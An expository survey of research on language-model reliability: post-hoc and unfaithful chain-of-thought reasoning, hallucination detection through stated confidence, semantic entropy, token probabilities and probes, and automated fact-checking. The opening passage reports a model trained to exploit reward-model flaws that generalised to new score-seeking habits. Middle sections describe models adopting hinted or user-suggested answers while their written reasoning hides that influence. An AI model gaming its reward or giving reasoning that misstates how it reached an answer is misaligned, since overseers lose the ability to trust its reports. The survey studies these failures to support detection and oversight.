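In 2025 work, Anthropic researchers examined how learning to score well with a reward model can affect a language model internally. They studied a version of Claude that colleagues had deliberately trained to cater to a list of supposed flaws in reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. When asked in a chat for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Some of the model's internal features represented the reward models' flaws, and one of these was active in all 100 test chats, whatever the topic. Suppressing such features changed the soup answer to "vegetables" and, in another test, cut the chance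 that the model would add an unrequested verse to a poem from about 48% to 12%.

Nobody had trained the model to add those verses. Its training documents said that reward models scored them highly, and it began adding them as it learned to exploit other flaws on the list. Preference training can therefore teach both particular habits and a general tendency to write whatever should score well. But this model had been trained on descriptions of the flaws and on exploiting them, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the tendency is in ordinary chatbots.

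### Reasoning written after the answer

Models often write out steps, called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. *Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning that a model writes after it has in effect settled on its answer. It can be logically valid and end in a correct answer, but it does not explain how the model arrived at that answer.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families for post-hoc reasoning in three ways. The models answered yes-or-no questions that required them to spot anachronisms, judge whether statements about sport were plausible, judge whether actions were socially acceptable, or deduce the order of objects.

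In the first test, the researchers tried to predict the model's answer before it had written any reasoning. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the averages as a probe. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations matched the probe. The AUROC measures how well these scores separated the "yes" answers from the "no" answers.

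The second test replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer immediately. In the third, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it pointed to the opposite answer. Both tests used 50 questions per task that the model had answered correctly. These are the results for the larger Gemma model.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of early prediction | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
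|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social judgments | 90% | 89% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 78% | 89% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

Writing out the reasoning barely affected accuracy on anachronisms and social judgments. The probe predicted nearly every answer on these tasks, and removing the reasoning changed almost nothing. The reasoning raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on deduction, where the answers were harder to predict. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four tasks.

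The sport result shows that predicting a model's answer early does not establish that its reasoning is post-hoc. The probe was very accurate, yet removing the reasoning changed about half of the answers. A probe can be accurate because it detects clues in the question that also shape the later reasoning, even if the model's answer is not yet determined. On anachronisms, the models did not need their reasoning to answer correctly, but misleading reasoning that supported the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78% of their answers. An early answer is therefore more like a default that later text can override than a final decision.

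To test whether the probe's direction influences the models' answers, Cox and colleagues steered the models along it, pushing correct "no" answers towards "yes" and correct "yes" answers towards "no". This changed more answers than pushing equally hard in a random direction, most clearly in the larger models. The random pushes still changed up to about half of the answers, which is the rate to expect if they disrupted a model so much that it guessed.

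Some of the altered reasoning supported the new answer with an invented fact. One model defended a false statement about sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated correct premises and then contradicted them, as when it noted that limes were the cheapest fruit but concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. The researchers argue that a model must still be able to reason to invent a suitable premise, so the steering must have done more than damage the model. But in a random sample of 200 altered answers, a judge model found invented premises that supported the conclusion in only 47. In 108, the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow from them, so general disruption probably explains many of the changes.

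The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may come from pushing the model towards the word "yes" rather than from changing an early decision. Stopping the steering just before the answer would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers left that for later work.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The evidence that written reasoning contributes to a model's answer is strongest for *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, early prediction was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on the answers. They suggest that reasoning models work out most of their answers while writing.

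Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly need recall, with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need several steps. At points throughout the reasoning, they tried to identify the model's eventual answer by three methods:

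- A probe read the activations so far.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had reached, if any.

The researchers call reasoning *performative* if the probe and the forced answer are right long before the text reveals a choice. On the recall questions, both were accurate from the start, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose, so zero means that both rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the harder questions reduced the mismatch but did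 not remove it.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the difference. Asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned the final answer a probability above 90% before the first step. On a question about Python 3, the probe's initial prediction was an answer that would have been right for Python 2. The prediction changed when the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

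Such changes of direction in the text are some evidence of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these moments are genuine, but the difference is only about twofold, so some may not be. They also found that the written change did not consistently come before or after the change in the activations.

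A model may keep writing after it has an answer because training rewards correct final answers far more than brevity. On the recall questions, stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence halved token use and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

Training data may also teach models to write reasoning that justifies an answer they already have. Developers sometimes give a model a question and its answer, ask it for reasoning that connects them, and train another model on the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing the answer reduced the first model's uncertainty about each token of the reasoning. Telling the model to hide the answer until the end kept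 the answer's words out of the reasoning but made the reasoning depend on the answer even more. Having it write an abstract outline first reduced this dependence, and models trained on the resulting text scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning that hid the answer.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe was less accurate at the start of the reasoning. In the smallest, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A stronger model should therefore reach an answer to more questions before it starts writing, though it will also attempt problems that need long reasoning.

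These experiments can establish what causes an answer in models whose internals researchers can inspect and alter, but not how common post-hoc reasoning is in the newest closed models, whose activations outsiders usually can't see. Most of the experiments also use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, because a probe can then predict the answer from a short list. An essay has no such list, so the results don't show how often an essay's thesis is determined before the model writes the argument for it.

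### What incomplete reasoning still reveals

Written reasoning can omit the reason for an answer and still contain useful evidence. Researchers often study such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the answer changes. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this with three small open models in *Catching rationalization in the act*. Some hints claimed that an expert favoured an option, some presented an option as the model's own earlier answer, and others put an option in a label that looked hidden. The researchers kept only the cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint.

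Before the model wrote anything, a probe could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. In one model, Qwen-3-8B, Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how accurately a probe could identify the option the hint favoured. On one set of questions, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance rate of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. This suggests that the hint affects the choice of answer even when the intermediate steps don't use it. But they did not alter these signals, so they have not shown that the signals cause the switch.

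Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five, which it could not do without a calculator. The prompt included a user's suggestion that the result was 4. Claude worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the internal features involved in this division, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the cosine changed to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Claude calculated the answer and ignored wrong suggestions.

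In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which the final answer matched the wrong hint. These models write their reasoning separately from the answer that users see. Words connected with the hint appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Reading the reasoning would therefore have revealed a possible sign of the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for reading only the answer.

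Those shares are approximate. Young searched for words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in long reasoning for other reasons, and a model can describe a hint without using any of the listed words. Some of the models might have chosen the same wrong option without a hint. A result for one model is also a poor guide to another, since the share of cases with hint words only in the reasoning ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

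Evidence that an answer did not come from the stated steps says little about whether the answer is right. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, identified the earlier steps that would justify each new step or answer. They then measured how much information the model drew from those steps, $D_2$, and how much more it drew from the rest of its earlier reasoning, $D_1$. The unfaithful share is

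$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

On mathematics problems and questions that need several facts, the model tended to be less certain of final answers that relied more on this undisclosed information. This reliance had a weak or inconsistent link with correctness. A reader who learns that an argument was written after its conclusion therefore still has to check the conclusion separately.

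## Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time it is asked, spread its probability over several tokens, or produce the activations typical of an unfamiliar name. Software can use these signs to flag likely errors without an outside source. All such methods assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. Some need only the model's text, while others need its token probabilities or activations.

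### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, such as "80%", along with its answer. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its 200 multiple-choice questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of famous books, and facts that are almost impossible to look up, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

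The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who picks one of four options at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models tested did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

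A good Brier score does not guarantee that a model's stated confidence will help find errors. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence was more useful because it covered the whole range and was higher when the model was more often right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

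Stated confidence can also be less reliable in some languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared it with token probabilities in seven models on multiple-choice questions. In English the two were about equally well calibrated. In African languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities.

One explanation is that models have a usable internal signal of accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activations that tracked accuracy well. The direction that controlled stated confidence was almost at right angles to it, so the two were nearly unrelated. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration.

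Developers can also train models to state their confidence more accurately. However, reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces, so a model that nearly always states the same number gives it few different values to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes training the model on examples with a wider range of values before reinforcement learning.

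### Asking the same question again

Another approach is to ask a question several times and compare the answers. They should agree on facts the model has learned and differ on details it has invented. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) samples further answers to the same prompt and flags statements that are inconsistent with them. One common version needs 20 extra answers and a second model to compare them (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, *HALT*, 2026).

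The comparison can be as simple as counting words. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later system, pools the sampled answers with the answer under test and estimates each word's probability from its frequency, counting close synonyms together. If nine answers name Huygens as the discoverer of Titan and one names Cassini, "Cassini" gets a low probability, which suggests it may be wrong. However, word counts can miss differences in meaning between sentences that use the same words.

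### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared the meanings of sampled answers instead of their wording. They aimed to detect arbitrary factual errors, meaning ones that change with the random choices made during sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one with a similar name.

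Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent answers to "What is the capital of France?" GPT-3.5 made these judgments in the main experiments.
3. Estimate the probability $p(c)$ of each group $c$, and calculate the entropy over the groups:

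$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c).$$

The standard version calculates $p(c)$ from the token probabilities of the answers. A *discrete* version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it needs only text, and it performs about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when Christiaan Huygens was born. Five answers give 1629, which is right, three give 1625 and two give 1632.

| Group | Answers | $p(c)$ | $-p(c)\ln p(c)$ |
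|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1629 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| 1625 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1632 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.030 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give the maximum of 2.30. Every answer to the question shares this score, so a user who received the correct year would get the same warning as one who received 1625. If all ten answers gave 1625, the entropy would be 0 and the method would miss the error.

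Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems, using six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790. The average was 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, and 0.698 for P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability it gives to "True".

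Grouping answers by meaning sometimes separates answers that are compatible. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and therefore reported uncertainty.

Longer texts need more work because each sentence can contain several claims. The researchers split 21 short biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the entropies. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but required many extra model calls for each paragraph.

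### Reading the token probabilities

Token probabilities are a by-product of the original answer, so a detector that uses them needs no extra samples. A common summary is perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$th of the answer's $n$ tokens. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own tokens low probabilities. But a token can have a low probability merely because the sentence could have continued in many equally good ways. In a long answer containing one doubtful date, the average may also hide the few tokens that matter.

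HALT, a detector built by Shapiro and colleagues, tracks how token probabilities change over the answer. At every token it records 20 probabilities, which cover the chosen token and its leading alternatives. It adds five summary measures, such as how evenly the probability is spread among the alternatives. A small neural network with 5 million parameters processes this sequence in both directions and bases its output on the 15% of positions with the strongest internal response. The researchers trained it on about 60,000 labelled responses and tested it on factual errors, faithfulness errors and faulty reasoning.

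With probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT scored 0.67 on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and gives equal weight to faulty and sound responses. The best detector that used only averages over the answer scored 0.43, so the order of the values matters. However, random guessing in the right proportions scores 0.51, which makes HALT's result less impressive. HALT's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for a detector that used only response length.

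Shapiro and colleagues also compared AUROCs on answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote itself, in three tasks that each included a text to work from.

| Detector | Extra answers needed | Conversational questions | Questions about Wikipedia passages | News summaries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SelfCheckGPT | Yes | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HALT | No | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

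No method is best on every task, and semantic entropy performs close to chance on two of them. HALT also has to be retrained for each model. When the version trained on Llama's probabilities was given probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Training a new version takes minutes on a single GPU.

### Training a probe to find invented names

A probe can detect errors that barely show in the output probabilities. The experiments on familiar names suggest why this could work, since some internal features respond to whether a model has facts about a name. A linear probe takes the list of activations $h$ at a token and computes

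$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for tokens labelled as faulty and low for the rest. The language model itself does not change. The main expense is the labels, because someone or something has to determine which statements are false.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented or wrong names, dates and citations in long answers. They had models write detailed answers about science, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or not. Those with "insufficient information" counted as unsupported, so some of the labelled errors may have been true but obscure.

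The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. A probe trained and tested on such labels may be better or worse at finding real errors than its score suggests.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is for a probe trained together with small adjustments to the language model.

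| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adjustments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had the largest advantage on long answers. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain token entropy (0.94) was slightly better than the linear probe (0.92). The results for mathematics are surprising because the training labels covered only names, dates and similar items.

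A probe runs while the model writes, adds almost no computation, and can flag a name as soon as it appears. In the long factual answers, the best probe caught 72% of unsupported items at a threshold that also flagged 10% of supported ones. If 5% of the items were unsupported, about 28% of the flagged items would be unsupported. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop a model mid-answer and make it abstain. This raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They concluded that the method was not yet reliable enough for practical use. It also isn't designed to detect false relationships between real things, such as the claim that Cassini discovered Titan.

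### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

Some probes have nearly perfect scores. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while detectors based on repeated sampling reached at most 0.541. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports 0.986 in English for a more elaborate probe that reads many layers.

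These scores come from test questions that resemble the training questions, so the probes may rely on patterns specific to the dataset. In Alvi and colleagues' trivia test, the right answers came from the answer key and the wrong ones from a small language model, so a probe could score well by detecting a difference in style.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tested how well probes trained on general questions work on biomedical ones. On four models, a standard probe called SAPLMA had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 when trained on biomedical questions, but only 0.55 to 0.64 when trained on general ones.

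Their remedy is to remove the part of the answer's activations that points in the same direction as the question's. If $h_A$ and $h_Q$ are the activations at the last tokens of the answer and the question, the probe receives

$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q.$$

This removes much of the information about the subject and keeps more of what is specific to the answer. The AUROC on the unfamiliar biomedical questions rose to between 0.72 and 0.78, and running the probe took less than 2% of the compute needed to generate the answer.

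In ordinary training data, wrong answers may be longer than right ones or phrased differently, and a probe can learn those differences. To avoid this, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. Each answer was equally likely to get either word, so its length and style alone could not reveal whether the word was appropriate.

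Probes for three small models were trained on one trivia dataset and tested on two others. The new probes beat conventional ones in five of six comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on the first test dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on the second. The new probes also read activations at a different token, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. On the second test dataset, the models often responded to ambiguous questions with requests for clarification, which were scored as errors.

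More varied training data can also help. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked on medical answers without special medical training. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on short ones. When tested on long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long ones. Semantic entropy needs no labelled errors, so it avoids the problem of unrepresentative training examples, but its performance still varies between tasks.

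### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

A model trained on text from 2024 may answer "146" every time when asked how many moons Saturn has. The answer is outdated, but the model's uncertainty would not reveal this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer.

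The table gives the range of AUROCs for detectors tested with trivia and science questions on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
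| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The definition almost guarantees that semantic entropy will fail, because the researchers selected errors that did not vary. Its score can fall below 0.5 because some right answers do vary. The decline in the other methods is more informative, since the definition does not require a probe to do worse.

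Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these make up a growing share of the total as models improve. This fits Kalai and colleagues' results on newer models, where a consistency check left about a third or more of each model's errors in place.

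Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit from the start. They designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which they called "confabulations", and said that errors learned from bad training data need a different remedy. Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that persist however one rephrases the question, which is almost the opposite meaning.

Kim and colleagues retested 14 methods for detecting or correcting factual errors, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Persistent errors made up 36% of wrong responses under ordinary instructions, but only 4% when some of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know". Most of the others became expressions of doubt. This supports the view that models often have a usable signal of uncertainty but answer anyway.

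The few remaining persistent errors were hard to find. The seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of them on average, though results varied greatly. They gave their highest scores to responses in which the model had already expressed doubt, averaging 0.57 compared with 0.42 for confident errors. A detector can therefore look good in a test by flagging doubts that any reader could see. Detectors that used internal signals were the best at finding persistent errors, and those that relied on stated confidence were the worst.

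A second model can also help because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues gave the answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores, which produced the improvement in the last row of the table. This method would probably help less with the moons of Saturn if both models had learned the same outdated number.

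### What preference training does to the signal

Preference training can make a model's answers more alike without making them more accurate. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one group of similar answers. Methods that compare samples cannot separate right from wrong answers to those questions, so their AUROC is 0.5. Token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions.

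To find the cause, Liu compared models at different stages of training. For the base version of Qwen3 14B, all the answers to a question fell into one group on 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the finished chat version. In a model with versions available from each training stage, the share was 0% for the base version, 1.5% after training on example answers, and 4.0% after preference training.

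The size of the effect depends on the model, the training recipe, and how one groups the answers. The share was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B, and 0.5% for Tulu 3, which combines preference training with rewards for answers that software can check. A looser measure of similarity put all ten answers in one group for 79% of the TruthfulQA questions instead of 40%.

Some signals remain useful despite the loss of variety. On school mathematics problems, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.72, and answering only the half of the problems with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But on TruthfulQA as a whole, its AUROC was only 0.52. Liu therefore recommends combining different kinds of signal instead of drawing more samples.

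### When users cannot see inside the model

People who use a chatbot through its website or app usually see only its text. They can ask how confident it is or repeat the question in a new chat, but they can't run HALT or an ordinary probe. Developers who pay for direct access sometimes get token probabilities too. Shapiro and colleagues write that most of these services provide them, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe access as often restricted. Companies don't normally give outsiders the activations of their closed models.

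One way around this is to have an open model read the closed model's text and run a probe on the open model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested this on faithfulness errors, including errors in text from two closed models. The evidence comes mostly from one English dataset, so the probes may have learned patterns specific to how that dataset was labelled. The study did not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a second model's activations instead of those of the model that wrote the text.

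Obeso and colleagues tested probes for factual errors on text from five open models. A probe's AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on its own model's. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, probably because those models state true facts that a smaller one has not learned. A probe built for a small open model may therefore be least accurate on text from the strongest closed models.

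## Checking claims against sources automatically

A program that looks up claims in a source can catch an error even when the model shows no sign of uncertainty, such as when it gives the same outdated number for a planet's moons every time. The program works on text from any model or person and doesn't need access to activations or token probabilities, but it has to find the right source and interpret it correctly.

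Two research projects set the pattern for such programs. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits machine-written biographies into short statements and checks each one against Wikipedia. In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google searches instead and can therefore check answers on many more subjects. Most later checkers follow some version of the same five steps:

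1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Find evidence about it.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports it.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

### Splitting a text into claims

Claim decomposition lets a checker judge the true and false parts of a sentence separately. The second sentence of the specimen passage was "Giovanni Cassini discovered it in 1655, and it is one of Saturn's 146 known moons." A checker first has to replace "it" with "Saturn's moon Titan". The replacement needs to include "Saturn's moon" because a search for "Titan" alone also finds a submersible and a family of Greek gods.

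The checker also has to settle how finely to split the sentence. Here are three ways to do it.

| Claims | False | True | Share true |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 2 | Cassini discovered Titan in 1655. Titan is one of Saturn's 146 known moons. | None | 0% |
| 4 | Cassini discovered Titan. Saturn has 146 known moons. | Someone discovered Titan in 1655. Titan is a moon of Saturn. | 50% |
| 6 | Cassini discovered Titan. Saturn has 146 known moons. | Someone discovered Titan. The discovery was in 1655. Titan is a moon. Titan orbits Saturn. | 67% |

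The sentence contains the same two errors each time, but its score rises from 0% to 67% as the split adds trivially true claims. Belikova and Rykov therefore count the splitting as part of the detector, and warn against comparing scores from programs that split differently. As one remedy, they discuss turning the claim verdicts back into sentence verdicts before comparing two programs. If a sentence fails whenever any of its claims fails, this one fails under all three splits, but a sentence verdict doesn't show which words are wrong.

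Splitting also removes the links between claims. A list of the three claims in the specimen's argument for life on Titan would leave out the word "so" and the invalid step it marks. A careless split can also drop a word such as "probably", so that the program checks a stronger claim than the one in the text.

### Finding evidence and judging support

For each claim, SAFE has a language model write five search queries in turn, looking at the results of each before writing the next. The model then decides whether the results support the claim. The search service returns short snippets of web pages, not the pages themselves. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that snippets are enough for facts that encyclopedias state in a sentence, but not for evidence in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long paper.

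In one example, a model cited a physics review for the claim that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could contribute to a certain rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the search snippets it read showed only that the review was about leptoquarks in general. A checker that opened the review found the passage that supported the claim. Snippets can also lead a checker to accept a false claim when an ambiguous phrase seems to confirm it.

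Evidence can support a claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined. Suppose a checker finds support for seven claims out of ten, contradicts one and can't settle the other two. The error rate is 10% if the unsettled claims count as sound, 30% if they count as errors, and 12.5% if the checker drops them. FActScore has only two labels, supported and unsupported, so it counts unsettled claims as errors. But an unsettled claim may be true and not written down anywhere the checker can search, as with the birthday of a private person.

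A checker can also find a clear but wrong answer in a source, such as NASA's outdated count of Saturn's moons. Searching more widely helps if other pages have the newer number, but not if they copied the old one.

### Adding up the verdicts

FActScore reports the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, which rewards short, safe answers. A model that writes one well-known fact about a drug scores 100%, even if it leaves out the drug's most dangerous side effect. Tests that check single claims therefore usually measure recall as well, meaning how much of the information an answer should contain is included. Someone then has to decide what that information is, which is much harder than checking the claims an answer makes, so most automatic fact-checking misses omissions.

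A model's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, since $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. A developer could truthfully report either figure.

### Small checkers for supplied documents

Many products find relevant documents and give them to a model along with the user's question, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A checker can then compare the answer with those documents instead of doing its own search. This comparison detects faithfulness errors, but it can't detect a factual error that the model copied accurately from a document.

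This narrower task suits small models trained for it, which cost far less to run than a large chatbot. MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) takes a document and a sentence and predicts whether the document supports the sentence. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) labels every token of an answer as supported or unsupported, so it can highlight the unsupported words.

Kovács and Recski tested LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, a collection of real model answers in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. They labeled each passage as either conflicting with the source document or "baseless", meaning that the document does not mention it, and as either evident or subtle. If the document gives only Titan's diameter, an answer that adds the date of its discovery contains baseless information, even if the date is right.

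Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has used a checker called HHEM since 2023 to rank language models by how often they add unsupported material to summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes its successor, FaithJudge, which departs from the trend towards small checkers by using an LLM as the judge. FaithJudge uses a pool of errors marked by people as examples, and it also checks question answering and text written from data tables. According to the paper, the human examples substantially improve its verdicts.

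Vectara has also moved its leaderboard to a larger and harder set of documents, meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's rate on the new documents can't be compared with an older model's rate on the old ones.

### A test with required citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because models were getting nearly perfect scores on easier tests. With web search, GPT-5 could answer about 95% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, and roughly 3% of that test's answer key is wrong. In HalluHard, models must write long answers on specialised subjects and cite a source for each factual claim.

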